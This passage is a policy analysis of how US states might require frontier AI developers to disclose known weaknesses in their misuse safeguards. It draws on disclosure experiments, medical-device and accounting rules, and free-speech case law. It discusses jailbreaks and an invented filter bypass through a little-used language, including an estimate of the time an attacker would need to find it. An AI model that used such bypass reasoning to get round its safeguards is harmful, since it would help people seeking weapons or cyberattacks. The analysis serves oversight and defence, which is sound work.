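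California and New York set no minimum for testing safeguards. If they required developers to disclose every known failure but not to run tests, developer B, whose framework promised only a committee review, would have even less reason to look for failures.

A developer's admission that it hasn't tested something can itself be informative. Polinsky and Shavell note that consumers should think worse of firms that choose not to test if firms have some idea of their own risk beforehand. A developer whose staff suspect that a filter is weak in one language has the most to lose from testing the filter in that language. A suspicious reader would therefore see "we did not test other languages" as a mild warning, but only if the developer were required to write it.

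Polinsky and Shavell also found that the choice of disclosure rule does not matter under strict liability, where a firm pays for all the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Consumers know they will be compensated, and the firm wants to know its product's risks because it will pay for any harm. This finding is of little help with catastrophic misuse because the victims are usually not customers, neither state law lets them sue, and the damage could exceed what any company can pay.

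All of this assumes that the state can sometimes find out whether a firm has unpublished results. If it can't, a developer can safely hide a bad result and has no need to avoid the test. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) find the same weakness in rules on training data, an "enforcement gap" between what companies must disclose and what anyone checks.

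### Do readers punish silence?

Unravelling depends on readers assuming the worst when a firm stays silent. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game. A sender sees a whole number from 1 to 5 and either shows it to a receiver or stays silent, but can't lie. The receiver then guesses the number and earns more for a more accurate guess, while the sender earns more when the guess is higher.

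In theory, only senders with a 1 should stay silent, and receivers who see nothing should guess 1. But if receivers guess 2.5 instead, a sender with a 2 will also do better by staying silent.

The senders showed good numbers and withheld bad ones. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence and guessed too high about the withheld numbers. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average and strongly related to how much they withheld. Receivers became more suspicious only when they repeatedly learned what silent senders had withheld.

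Receivers in the game could easily suspect a silent sender, because they knew the sender had the number. Readers of a system card don't know whether the developer has found a weakness it doesn't mention. They also get little feedback, because a developer releases only a few major models a year and an omitted weakness may never become public. On the other hand, some of them read these documents for a living, and can compare several developers and ask questions.

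### Does a warning make advice more honest?

Even when a firm discloses something unfavourable, readers may not be better informed. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) studied what happens when advisers disclose a conflict of interest. Cain's thesis of the same title has the full figures.

The experiment used 147 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University and six jars of coins worth $18.16 on average. "Estimators" saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and earned more for accurate estimates of its value. "Advisers" examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator. In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate. In the other two groups, they earned more when it was too high. Estimators in only one of these two groups were told this, in large bold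 type under the suggestion.

| Average result | Shared interest in accuracy | Conflict kept secret | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus the adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

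Disclosure more than doubled advisers' exaggeration. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect estimators to discount the advice. Advisers may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing. After the warning, estimators moved about $2.50 further from the advice, but the advice had risen by $4.

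The evidence that disclosure hurt the estimators is weaker than the evidence that it distorted the advice. The rise in their errors was statistically significant, but the fall in their earnings just missed the usual 5% threshold. The errors are also harder to interpret because even honest advisers undervalued the coins in the jars. An inflated suggestion could therefore be closer to the truth, and an estimator who sensibly discounted it could end up further away. The average estimate under disclosure was almost exactly right, although individual estimates were further off.

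A second study in the thesis dealt with this problem. In it, 261 participants estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, each with the same adviser throughout. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested $236,137 on average if they kept the conflict secret and $255,394 if they disclosed it. Disclosure again made the advice worse, even though the advisers had to advise the same person in the next round, but this time estimators discounted the advice significantly and in the right direction.

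Warnings about a misleading number may not help readers discount it, whether they are vague or specific. Cain describes a test in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some students were told that the source wanted a high answer, or a low one. Others were told that the number was random, or read a standard disclaimer that the source "may have been trying" to influence them. The students' answers shifted strongly towards the suggested numbers, and none of the warnings made a significant difference. Someone who reads that a safeguard "blocked 99% of harmful requests" may likewise rely on the 99%, even if the next sentence describes the test's limits.

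### Later studies and contrary findings

Later experiments don't all agree. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, studied strategic exaggeration and moral licensing further and again found that disclosure can backfire. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, reused the coin-jar task but gave advisers a reputation to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. The second finding is more hopeful for AI, though developers compete mainly on what their models can do.

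Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that laboratory results conflict. In some experiments, feedback, penalties or professional norms reduced the harm from disclosure. They reply that disclosure tends to work in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain isn't a neutral judge, since he helped produce the original result, but the objection is reasonable because a developer that overrates its safeguards may well believe what it writes.

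These experiments also tested a different kind of disclosure. A conflict of interest gives readers a reason for distrust but doesn't show them how far to adjust. A known limit is much easier to use. If a developer reports that its filter doesn't connect separate conversations, a customer can add monitoring that does. The closest match to the coin-jar warning is a general caveat such as "no safeguard is perfect", which might make a developer more comfortable making a confident claim elsewhere in the report.

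### From students to large companies

Participants in the coin-jar game each decided alone and stood to gain a few dollars, whereas many people write a system card and lawyers review it. Moral licensing depends on an individual's guilt, so it may matter less in a company, or it may matter more if each writer thinks someone else is responsible. Strategic exaggeration requires only predicting how readers will react, which a company can do at least as well as a student.

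Companies also face pressures that the games left out. An attorney general can demand documents, an employee can report a hidden result, and the same few experts read every major report and remember the last one. These pressures should make large developers more candid than the students were. But the companies also have far more to lose from an admission, and the experiments can't show which effect is larger. The experiments are better evidence about readers than about companies, since people who read a report quickly and learn little about what it left out are much like the students who guessed too high.

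## Rules in other fields that require protection to be described as incomplete

EU law requires makers of medical devices to tell users which risks remain after all protective measures are in place. US law forbids companies from calling their financial controls effective if they know of a serious weakness in them. Both duties go further than the state laws on frontier AI. The accounting rule has applied since 2004, so there is evidence of how large companies respond to it. In studies of companies that had to correct their accounts, only a fifth to a third had reported a weakness beforehand.

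### A medical device from hazard to label

Annex I of the EU's Medical Devices Regulation sets out what makers must do about risk, and the international standard ISO 14971 gives them a method. For example, an infusion pump feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. If a nurse types 50 instead of 5 (the figures are invented), the patient could get an overdose of painkiller and stop breathing. The maker must estimate how likely and how severe this harm is, including under misuse it can readily foresee, and compare the result with criteria for acceptable risk.

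Annex I sets the order in which the maker must reduce the risk: safe design first, then protective measures such as alarms, then warnings and training. The maker can't substitute a warning for a design change that would have worked. This maker can't cap the pump's speed because other drugs need a fast flow, so it adds a library of maximum doses that blocks any entry above the limit. In an emergency, nurses can skip the library by switching to basic mode.

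Suppose there is one overdose per million infusions with the library on and one per 40,000 in basic mode. If nurses use basic mode 2% of the time, the overall rate is

0.98/1,000,000 + 0.02/40,000 ≈ 1 in 680,000.

The maker must then check whether the library creates new dangers, such as a wrong limit that delays an urgent dose. The maker also judges the residual risk from each hazard and from the pump as a whole. Even if it finds both acceptable, Annex I requires it to "inform users of any residual risks", and the instructions for use must include them. ISO 14971 is slightly less demanding and requires disclosure only of "significant" residual risks.

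The manual might read: "The dose limits do not work in basic mode. If you use it, have a second person check the rate." The first sentence discloses a known limit, and the second gives the nurse a precaution. The hospital can use the information too. If its nurses choose basic mode for 30% of infusions, its overdose rate is about 1 in 120,000, more than five times the maker's estimate. If the maker wrote only that the overdose protection met all safety requirements, the manual would be accurate, but the hospital would have no reason to check how often nurses switch the limits off.

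Makers of the simplest devices mostly check their own compliance. For riskier ones, including infusion pumps, a notified body (an independent organisation that a national authority has approved) reviews the maker's documentation. The public is guaranteed less information than users are, because only makers of implants and of devices in the highest risk class must publish a summary that covers residual risks.

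Two other provisions discourage makers from staying silent about risks. Article 7 of the regulation prohibits them from misleading people by "failing to inform the user or the patient of a likely risk". This expressly covers omissions, as did a rule that New York's legislators dropped from the RAISE Act. Makers must also report serious incidents to the authorities, including events that might have caused death or serious harm but didn't. Disclosing specific side effects can reduce this reporting, because expected side effects are exempt from individual reports if the maker has clearly documented them for users, quantified them in its technical file and tracks how often they occur.

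Most evidence on how often makers hide known risks comes from individual cases. One of the clearest is from the United States, where different rules apply. In 2002 Guidant found that one of its implanted heart defibrillator models could short-circuit. It corrected the design but kept selling older units, and most doctors learned of the fault only in 2005, after a 21-year-old patient had died. Guidant argued that the fault was rare and that a warning might have led to replacement operations riskier than the fault itself. In 2010 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges over what it had told the Food and Drug Administration, the US device regulator, and a court later ordered it to pay about $296 million. Guidant's argument about needless operations was serious, but it didn't justify withholding the information from the people who needed to weigh that risk.

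### When a company may not call its controls effective

Section 404 of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 requires the management of every public company to assess the company's internal controls over financial reporting each year. These controls are the procedures that prevent or catch errors in the accounts. *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, defines a material weakness as a deficiency in these controls that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will not be prevented or detected in time.

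Suppose one employee can both add a supplier and approve payments to it, and nobody reviews the payments. If enough money is paid this way to distort the company's accounts, the company has a material weakness even if nobody has stolen anything. The accounting rule covers what could go wrong, whereas most of the incident duties in the state AI laws apply only after somebody has been hurt.

Item 308 of the SEC's rules, as LegalFix reproduces it, requires management to disclose any material weakness in the annual report. If there is one, management "is not permitted to conclude" that the controls are effective. A company therefore can't disclose the supplier problem and still call its controls effective, even if its other controls are good, unless they are good enough to stop the problem from being a material weakness.

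The rule covers only weaknesses that management has identified, so a company that does not look for weaknesses has none to disclose. The assessment describes the controls at the end of the financial year, so a company that finds a weakness and fixes it before then can still reach a favourable conclusion. This gives it a reason to fix the weakness quickly.

Larger companies must also have an outside auditor give an opinion on their controls. GAO found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the first year a company had to do this. In May 2026 the SEC proposed limiting the requirement to companies with at least $2 billion of shares in public hands. Law professor Georgiev (2026), who opposes the proposal in its current form, writes that about 81% of the domestic companies the SEC analysed would have no such check by default.

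### How often companies warned investors first

When a company corrects its published accounts, researchers can check whether its earlier reports disclosed weak controls. *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2011) describes a study, published in full in 2012, of companies whose misstatements could be traced to weak controls. Only 32.4% had reported a material weakness while their accounts were wrong. The others had reported that their controls were effective, and the share reporting a weakness fell over time.

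A later study by the same two researchers and Biyu Wu covered 659 companies that restated their accounts between late 2004 and 2010. The American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404* reports that 134 of them, or 20%, had disclosed weaknesses before restating. Another 314 acknowledged a weakness only when they restated. Of the 448 companies that acknowledged a weakness at some point, 30% did so before restating, which is close to the earlier result.

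Auditors did little better. In a 2023 study cited by GAO, 34% of 53 larger companies that restated had received an adverse opinion from their auditor in the misstatement period or the year before. In GAO's own sample, management admitted the problem much more readily once the error was public, citing ineffective controls in 93 of 100 restatements from 2022 and 2023.

These figures don't measure concealment alone, because some managers and auditors will have missed the weakness, and companies don't have to disclose a weakness that nobody has identified. But Rice and Weber found that incentives mattered. Companies that needed outside capital were less likely to report existing weaknesses, as were larger companies and those that paid their auditor more for other services. Companies were more likely to report weaknesses if their auditor put in more effort or if they had recently changed auditor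 or management. The finding on size is less certain than the rest, because a master's thesis that repeated the analysis over a longer period, *Disclosure behavior of non-restating firms* (Janssen, 2018), confirmed most of the results but found that larger companies reported more.

The studies also sample only companies that restated, so they leave out some of the rule's successes, such as companies that disclosed a weakness and fixed it before it caused an error. Rice and Weber say it is unclear whether their results apply to companies that never restated. The true disclosure rate may well be higher than a third, but nobody can count the weaknesses that were never reported and never caused a visible error.

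Companies that had disclosed weaknesses before a restatement were about 6% more likely to face SEC action and 5 to 10% more likely to face a class action than companies that hadn't, according to the American Accounting Association. Their top managers were 15 to 26% more likely to lose or leave their jobs. The researchers controlled for the size and length of the misstatement and for the stock market's reaction. They suggest that an earlier disclosure makes it hard for managers to claim they didn't know. A frontier developer has the same worry, since a weakness it admits in a system card could become evidence of what it knew.

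The reports are still useful to investors as warnings, although a clean report is only mild reassurance. In the 2023 study that GAO cites, auditors had given adverse opinions to only about 6% of the companies whose accounts turned out to be reliable, compared with 34% of those that restated. The American Accounting Association (2017) describes another study, in which companies with reported weaknesses were 80 to 90% more likely than others to reveal fraud later. Auditors had reported a weakness before 36 of the 127 frauds examined.

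Companies can also keep disclosing a weakness instead of fixing it. In January 2019 the SEC brought proceedings against four companies for failing to fix longstanding weaknesses, according to National Law Review's *SEC Administrative Proceedings Against Public Companies for Failure to Remediate Material Weaknesses* (2019). The SEC could act because US law requires public companies to maintain adequate controls as well as to report on them. California and New York have no general requirement that misuse safeguards be adequate, so a developer there could disclose the same weakness every year.

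### AI rules already in print

The EU's AI Act applies much of device law's approach to high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Article 9, as adopted in 2024, requires the provider to reduce risks until it judges the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system overall. As in device law, the provider must start with design, then add protective measures, then provide information.

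Article 13 of the AI Act comes closer to requiring disclosure of known limits than anything in the two state laws. The instructions for use must state the system's "limitations of performance", including the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for which the provider tested it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect those levels or create risks under reasonably foreseeable misuse. Article 15 requires systems to resist outsiders who try to exploit their vulnerabilities, for example with inputs designed to make them fail.

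If the hypothetical filter were part of a high-risk system, its developer would probably have to report both the 99% result and the filter's failure in one language. But a general chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because someone could ask it about pathogens. The category depends mainly on what a system is for, so these articles don't cover most of the misuse that the frontier laws address.

They also don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are generally covered only if their design later changes significantly.

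The same regulation introduced a much stricter rule for one kind of misuse, effective 2 December 2026. It bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, if this is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. According to the recitals, providers must take account of foreseeable ways around the safeguards and respond when someone reports one. Safeguards can be adequate even if they only "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material, so the law accepts partial protection. The provider doesn't have to publish what its safeguards fail to block, but a known and easily repeated bypass could make it illegal to put the product on the market.

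The most relevant US text is the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. Its item Manage 1.4 calls for organisations to document negative residual risks to those who acquire an AI system and to its end users, and defines these risks as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". The framework explains elsewhere that this documentation will inform users, but Manage 1.4 doesn't call for publication. The item also doesn't cover risks to people who neither acquire nor use the system, and victims of misuse are usually in this group.

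NIST's Manage 1.4 could still affect frontier developers through SB 53, which requires them to describe how they approach incorporating national standards into their frameworks. A developer that promised to follow Manage 1.4 in full would have to keep that promise, but could do so with an internal document.

### The four rules compared

| Rule | Does a known weakness bar a favourable conclusion? | Who checks? | Does the public see it? | Does the text become boilerplate? |
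|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Only if the remaining risk is unacceptable | A notified body, except for most of the simplest devices | Users do; the public gets a summary for implants and the highest-risk devices | It can, if a manual buries the important warning among dozens of minor ones |
| Company accounts | Yes, if the weakness is material | Management, plus an auditor at larger companies | Yes, in the annual report | Less easily, since management must state whether controls are effective, but companies can repeat the same weakness for years |
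| AI Act, high-risk systems | Only if the remaining risk is unacceptable | Mostly the provider for stand-alone systems; often a notified body for AI in products | Instructions go to the businesses using the system, and for many stand-alone systems into a public database | Unknown, as the rules don't apply yet |
| NIST framework | No | Nobody, unless the organisation arranges it | Not necessarily | Likely, since nobody has to read the document |

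The first column matters most for adequacy statements. If the invented developer knew that prompts in one little-used language got past both its filter and the model's refusals, a rule like the one for devices would still let it conclude that the overall risk is acceptable, for instance because monitoring user accounts catches most offenders. But it would have to disclose the gap next to that conclusion. A rule like the one for accounts would prevent it from calling its safeguards effective at all if the gap were serious enough.

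The accounting rule is harder to evade with vague wording, but because one material weakness decides the conclusion, a company has a strong reason to classify a problem as slightly less than material. Device makers face less of this pressure because they can admit a risk and still sell the product. For misuse safeguards, an accounting-style rule could also become uninformative if it counted every universal jailbreak as a material weakness. The UK AI Security Institute found one in every model it tested that was released up to October 2025, so all the developers would have had to write "not effective", whether their safeguards took minutes or hours to break.

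How much the duty achieves depends largely on what is in the second column. Even with outside auditors and the threat of SEC action, most of the companies in these studies that restated their accounts gave no warning. A disclosure duty for AI developers without an independent check would probably do worse.

### Hazards that don't read the manual

A warning about basic mode in the pump's manual can make typing errors rarer and won't make them more common. The maker can also use last year's overdose rate to predict next year's if hospitals keep using the pump in much the same way. But people trying to misuse an AI model may read a disclosure about its safeguards and change what they do. If the developer names the language in which its filter fails, someone whose harmful requests used to get through 1% of the time may switch to that language and succeed almost every time, and the published 1%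 is then no longer a good guide to the risk.

The comparison with medical devices is also weak because the user of an AI model may be the person the safeguard is meant to stop. A nurse wants the patient to be safe, so telling the nurse about basic mode helps protect the patient. The people who could act on a warning about misuse are mostly businesses that build on the model, companies that screen DNA orders, regulators, and others like them. A rule that copied device law and put every known limit in the user manual would inform attackers as well as defenders.

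Accounting is a somewhat closer comparison, since a dishonest employee could exploit a published weakness. But exploiting the supplier problem requires a job in the right department, whereas anyone with an account can try a jailbreak. Companies with reported weaknesses have a higher rate of fraud, but the reports may not have caused it. The weak controls may have made fraud easier before they were reported, and some of the frauds may have begun by then.

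Device regulators have had to deal with attackers too. In July 2015 the Food and Drug Administration publicly warned that someone with access to a hospital's network could take control of Hospira's Symbiq infusion pumps and change the dose. It knew of no such attack, but it urged hospitals to stop using the pumps and to disconnect them from the network until they did. The warning may have alerted some attackers to the weakness, but every hospital that followed the advice was protected. Customers of an AI developer can do less about an unfixed jailbreak, because other people can keep using the model after they stop.

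## How a rule could require candid reporting of partial protection

A rule could require developers to publish the type and severity of each known weakness in their safeguards, and to give the dangerous details only to a regulator and an auditor. No frontier AI rule requires this yet, but New York's regulator may be able to adopt much of it without new legislation.

### What a developer would have to state

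Each safeguard's entry would begin with a claim narrow enough for an outsider to test, such as that the filter blocks at least 98% of single requests in English for help with listed pathogens. Readers could also see that the developer claims nothing about other languages.

The developer would also describe the attackers the safeguard is meant to stop, by their skill, time and money. A filter may stop a student who spends an evening trying to get around it but fail against a group with $50,000, so calling it "effective" means little unless the developer specifies against whom.

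The rule would require developers to report what access the testers had and how many hours they spent alongside each test result, because the same safeguard can take one team hundreds of hours to break and another team ten. Developers could group similar tests as long as they reported the worst result in each group, which would stop them from summarising only their best results.

Most obviously, the state laws don't require developers to list unrepaired weaknesses. Severity should mean how often a method of exploiting a weakness works and how much effort it takes. If developers could use labels such as "moderate" instead, they would be tempted to understate severity, just as companies are tempted to classify an accounting problem as slightly less than material.

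The entry also needs to list the products, users and languages that the safeguard doesn't cover or that the developer hasn't tested. Otherwise, a business might assume that the version it buys has the same account monitoring as the developer's own website.

To report the remaining risk, the developer would give the share of dangerous test tasks that still succeed with every safeguard on, along with a range of uncertainty. This figure isn't a forecast of real attacks. Nobody can predict well how many people will attempt them, and a rule that required such a prediction would be harder to defend in an American court.

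A numerical trigger for updates would leave less room for argument than the EU code's phrase "materially undermined". LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* suggests that uncertainty about the scope of the EU's incident duty may partly explain why OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026. But a numerical threshold has to allow for chance variation. If testers complete 4 of 200 tasks, a rule that requires an update whenever the rate doubles would be triggered by chance in about one repeat test in twenty. Requiring an update only when the rate exceeds the top of the published range, here about 5%, would reduce that to fewer than one in 300.

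Finally, the rule would bar developers from calling their safeguards adequate without including the list of known limits alongside the claim. Otherwise a developer could publish the list on an obscure page and put only the favourable conclusion in its launch announcement.

### A model clause and a sample entry

The clause below is an illustration, not the text of any bill. It covers human-directed cyberattacks, which the current state laws leave out.

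> **Known limits of safeguards**
>
> 1. With each transparency report, a large frontier developer shall publish an entry for every safeguard on which its decision to release the model depends and which is meant to prevent help with weapons of mass casualty or major cyberattacks, whether or not a person directs the attack.
> 2. The entry shall state:
>    - (a) what the developer claims the safeguard does, and under which conditions;
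>    - (b) the skill, time and money of the attackers it is meant to stop;
>    - (c) every test of the safeguard, with its results and the testers' access and hours; the developer may group similar tests if it gives the worst result in each group;
>    - (d) every weakness the developer knows of and has not repaired, by type, with how often attempts to exploit it succeed and the effort they take;
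>    - (e) the products, users, uses and languages that the safeguard does not cover or for which the developer has not tested it;
>    - (f) the share of dangerous test tasks that succeed with all safeguards on, with a range of uncertainty.
> 3. If the developer learns of a result above the range in 2(f), it shall update the entry within ten working days.
> 4. A developer shall not call its safeguards adequate, effective or sufficient, in these or similar words, unless the current entry accompanies the statement.

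The invented developer might complete its entry as follows a month after launch, just after a researcher reports the language bypass. All the numbers are invented.

| Item | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The biology filter blocks at least 98% of single requests in English for help with listed pathogens and toxins |
| Attackers | People with basic training in biology, up to 100 hours and $5,000; not groups that can open many unconnected accounts |
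| Tests | Filter alone: 990 of 1,000 single English requests blocked. All safeguards on, in English: eight testers, 320 hours, told when the filter blocked them; 4 of 200 tasks completed. The same test in one other language: 120 of 200 completed |
| Unrepaired weaknesses | Requests in one little-used language usually pass both the filter and the model's refusals, and need no special skill; repair due in three weeks. The filter reads each conversation separately, so it can miss split tasks |
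| Not covered or not tested | 48 of the 50 languages the model supports; approved research customers, who use the model without the filter |
| Remaining risk | English: 2% of tasks (range 0.5% to 5%). Affected language: 60% (range 53% to 67%). Other languages: unknown |

An adequacy statement about the same safeguard might read: "We assessed the risk of biological misuse with our safeguards in place and consider them adequate for release." At launch, before anyone had found the bypass, this statement would probably have satisfied both state laws as a summary of the assessment's result.

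Readers can act on the entry in ways they can't act on the adequacy statement. A DNA synthesis company could check orders more carefully for the next few weeks, and a business that serves only English speakers could block other languages. An official could ask why the developer had tested only two of the 50 languages. But the entry could also make the safeguards look worse than they are, since a newspaper might quote the 60% without mentioning that it applied to one language for a few weeks.

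### Three levels of detail

Industry groups objected to California's July 2025 draft because published weaknesses can help attackers. A rule can reduce that danger by limiting each reader to the details they can use.

| Reader | What it learns about the language gap | What it can do | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | One little-used language gets past the filter, how often, and when the repair is due | Take precautions and compare developers | Attackers start looking for the language |
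| The regulator | The name of the language and the repair plan | Question the developer, and warn others with similar filters | Leaks, or too few experts to act on the details |
| The auditor | The requests that worked, the test logs and the internal reports | Repeat the attack, and check that the list is complete | The developer chooses and pays the auditor |

Naming the language in which a filter is weak helps an attacker much more than admitting that such a language exists. Suppose the filter is weak in one of 100 languages, and an attacker tries them in random order with one request in each. The developer bans an account after three blocked requests, and each replacement takes two hours to set up. The search then takes about 32 hours on average, while an attacker who knows the language gets through at once. The admission alone saves the attacker none of that time. But it makes the search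 look worthwhile, so someone who would have given up after ten languages may continue.

A developer could report a weakness to the regulator within ten working days and ask to delay the public entry until it had repaired the weakness, for at most 45 days. DNA companies and customers would get no warning during that time, so the regulator should be able to refuse the delay if these companies and customers could do more with the information than attackers could.

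The rule should also specify what a developer can never withhold. Oregon requires drug makers to report on price rises, and its agency receives all the information but normally doesn't publish what companies mark as trade secrets. The Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025) records 4,865 secrecy claims in 1,112 reports by May 2020, more than four per report. The state had never published any of the information claimed as secret. A developer should have to publish at least the existence of a weakness, its type and how often attempts to exploit it succeed.

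### Numbers that don't compare, and tests that nobody runs

One developer's 2% and another's 6% would still be comparable only if both figures came from the same test, which a public institute or an approved auditor could run on every model. The tester would have to keep the tasks secret and replace them regularly, or developers would train their filters to pass.

A standard format would help too. Illinois's new law, SB 315, requires developers to provide their risk summaries in machine-readable form. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes this as a way to make claims about models easier to verify. Even without a common test, readers could follow one developer's results from model to model if the developer kept its method the same or reported any changes to it.

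A duty to publish every result can give developers a reason to test less, so the clause would also need to set a minimum amount of testing. It could require developers to test jailbreaks, tasks split across conversations, and repeated attempts, and to run a basic test in every language the model supports. Both state laws already make developers list those languages, and a developer can translate a test set by machine at little cost.

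Spot checks would be a weaker substitute because they catch widespread weaknesses much better than isolated ones. If an auditor tested three of 50 languages at random and the filter failed in only one of the 50, the auditor would have a 6% chance of finding that failure. If the filter failed in ten, the chance of finding at least one failure would be about 50%.

The regulator could revise the list of required tests each year using the weaknesses that developers had reported. Developers would also have to list the conditions they had not tested, so the remaining gaps would be visible.

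The direct cost would be small for companies of this size. OpenAI's red-teamers spent 1,375 hours on one layer of GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards. At an assumed $300 an hour, that is about $410,000, or less than 0.1% of the $500 million revenue threshold for large frontier developers. Delaying a release by several weeks could cost much more.

### Whether candid developers need a safe harbour

Admitting a weakness can drive away customers and attract lawsuits. A safe harbour could reduce the legal risk by protecting companies from liability if they meet set conditions.

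Legal protection for a developer that discloses a weakness should be narrow. It should cover only penalties under the disclosure law itself, and only if the developer listed the weakness on time and repaired it by the date it gave. If listing a weakness excused all the harm that followed, a developer could release a model with safeguards that fail 60% of the time, list that weakness and owe victims nothing. The narrower protection would not affect victims' claims or penalties for misleading statements the developer made before listing the weakness.

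But a safe harbour this narrow would achieve little under the two present state laws, which don't penalise weak safeguards as such and already exempt reasonable statements made in good faith. Developers have more to fear from consumer-protection suits, private claims and federal action like the order that led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5. A state can limit its own claims, but not the federal government's. New York's act preserves all rights and remedies under existing law, according to the State Senate's published text, so the state's regulator couldn't limit even the state's claims. A broader safe harbour there would need a new statute.

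Requiring every large developer to report known weaknesses would probably better protect the candid ones. OpenAI's published count of six jailbreaks stands out partly because few competitors publish a comparable number. The penalty for omitting a weakness must also outweigh the harm a developer would suffer by admitting it, and New York's maximum of $1 million for a first violation may well be too low.

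### Free-speech limits in the United States

A company can challenge a disclosure law in the United States as compelled speech under the First Amendment. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three standards that courts use:

- **Strict scrutiny** is the usual standard when a law dictates what someone must say. The state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive.
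- **Intermediate scrutiny** applies to commercial speech, such as advertising. The law must directly advance a substantial interest without going further than necessary.
- **Zauderer review**, named after a 1985 case, applies to commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial. Most laws pass it.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ordered a preliminary injunction against parts of a California transparency law. Those provisions required large social media companies to report to the Attorney General twice a year on whether and how they defined hate speech, disinformation and several other kinds of content, and on what they did about them. The court accepted that a company's existing moderation policies may be commercial speech, but held that its "opinions about and reasons for those policies" are different, and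 therefore applied strict scrutiny.

The provisions probably failed that standard because the state could have informed users in less intrusive ways, perhaps by requiring a sample of removed posts without an explanation. The court didn't decide whether that would be lawful. It also didn't rule on the law's more general requirements, such as the one that companies describe how they enforce their terms of service.

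The blocked provisions included a requirement to report plain statistics on flagged posts, which was blocked because the law sorted the posts into the same contested categories. A rule on safeguards should therefore avoid categories that require developers to adopt the state's opinion. It could require them to report how often a jailbreak worked in a test, which is a fact, without requiring them to judge whether that is "unacceptable".

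Later rulings suggest that courts are more likely to uphold disclosure rules when they cover facts about a company's own products. In *Stolfi*, the Ninth Circuit upheld Oregon's drug-price reporting requirement under intermediate scrutiny because the reports concerned specific products on the market. The reports even had to explain the factors behind a price rise, although one judge thought some of the requirements went beyond commercial speech.

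The most useful ruling for a duty to report on safeguards is *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, which a divided Ninth Circuit panel decided on 9 November 2026. It concerned two California climate laws. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) reports that the state may, for now, make companies disclose emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. The court found that requirements to report suppliers' and customers' emissions and climate-related financial risk were probably unconstitutional. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court contrasted facts about past emissions with predictions about uncertain events, such as future laws and lawsuits.

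By that reasoning, test results and known weaknesses resemble a company's own emissions because they are facts about its product. A forecast of how many criminals will misuse an AI model looks more like the blocked risk reports, and it also concerns other people's conduct. The model clause therefore defines remaining risk as a measured success rate.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act may be more open to legal challenge than the model clause because they require summaries of risk assessments. The Ninth Circuit has also blocked a California law that required online services to report on risks to children, according to Sokhansanj and Arnold. California could argue that SB 53 covers only assessments that developers make under their own frameworks. But the court gave little weight to a similar argument in *X Corp.*, where the state said that companies had to report only policies they already had.

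A rule that requires only factual disclosures could still fail in court. Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges may be warier of disclosures that make a product look harmful or undercut the company's own message, and a list of safeguard weaknesses would do both. A state would also need evidence that its rule works. In *Sanchez*, the court credited studies finding that mandatory reporting cut emissions by about 7% to 8%, but rejected the state's argument about misleading claims because the state had not proved it. The experiments on whether disclosure helps readers are much less favourable.

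The bar on unsupported adequacy statements raises a separate question because it restricts what a developer may say. The bar may be easier to defend, since it applies only when a company chooses to make a claim, and *Zauderer* was about misleading advertising. The state would still have to show that adequacy statements without the list mislead people.

The law is also unsettled. *X Corp.* and *Sanchez* were preliminary rulings. In March 2026, a trial judge refused to block a California law on training data that xAI had challenged, but wrote that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" later. xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling could undo other AI disclosure rules. Ninth Circuit decisions bind federal trial courts in California, but not in New York or Illinois.

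### Who could adopt such a rule

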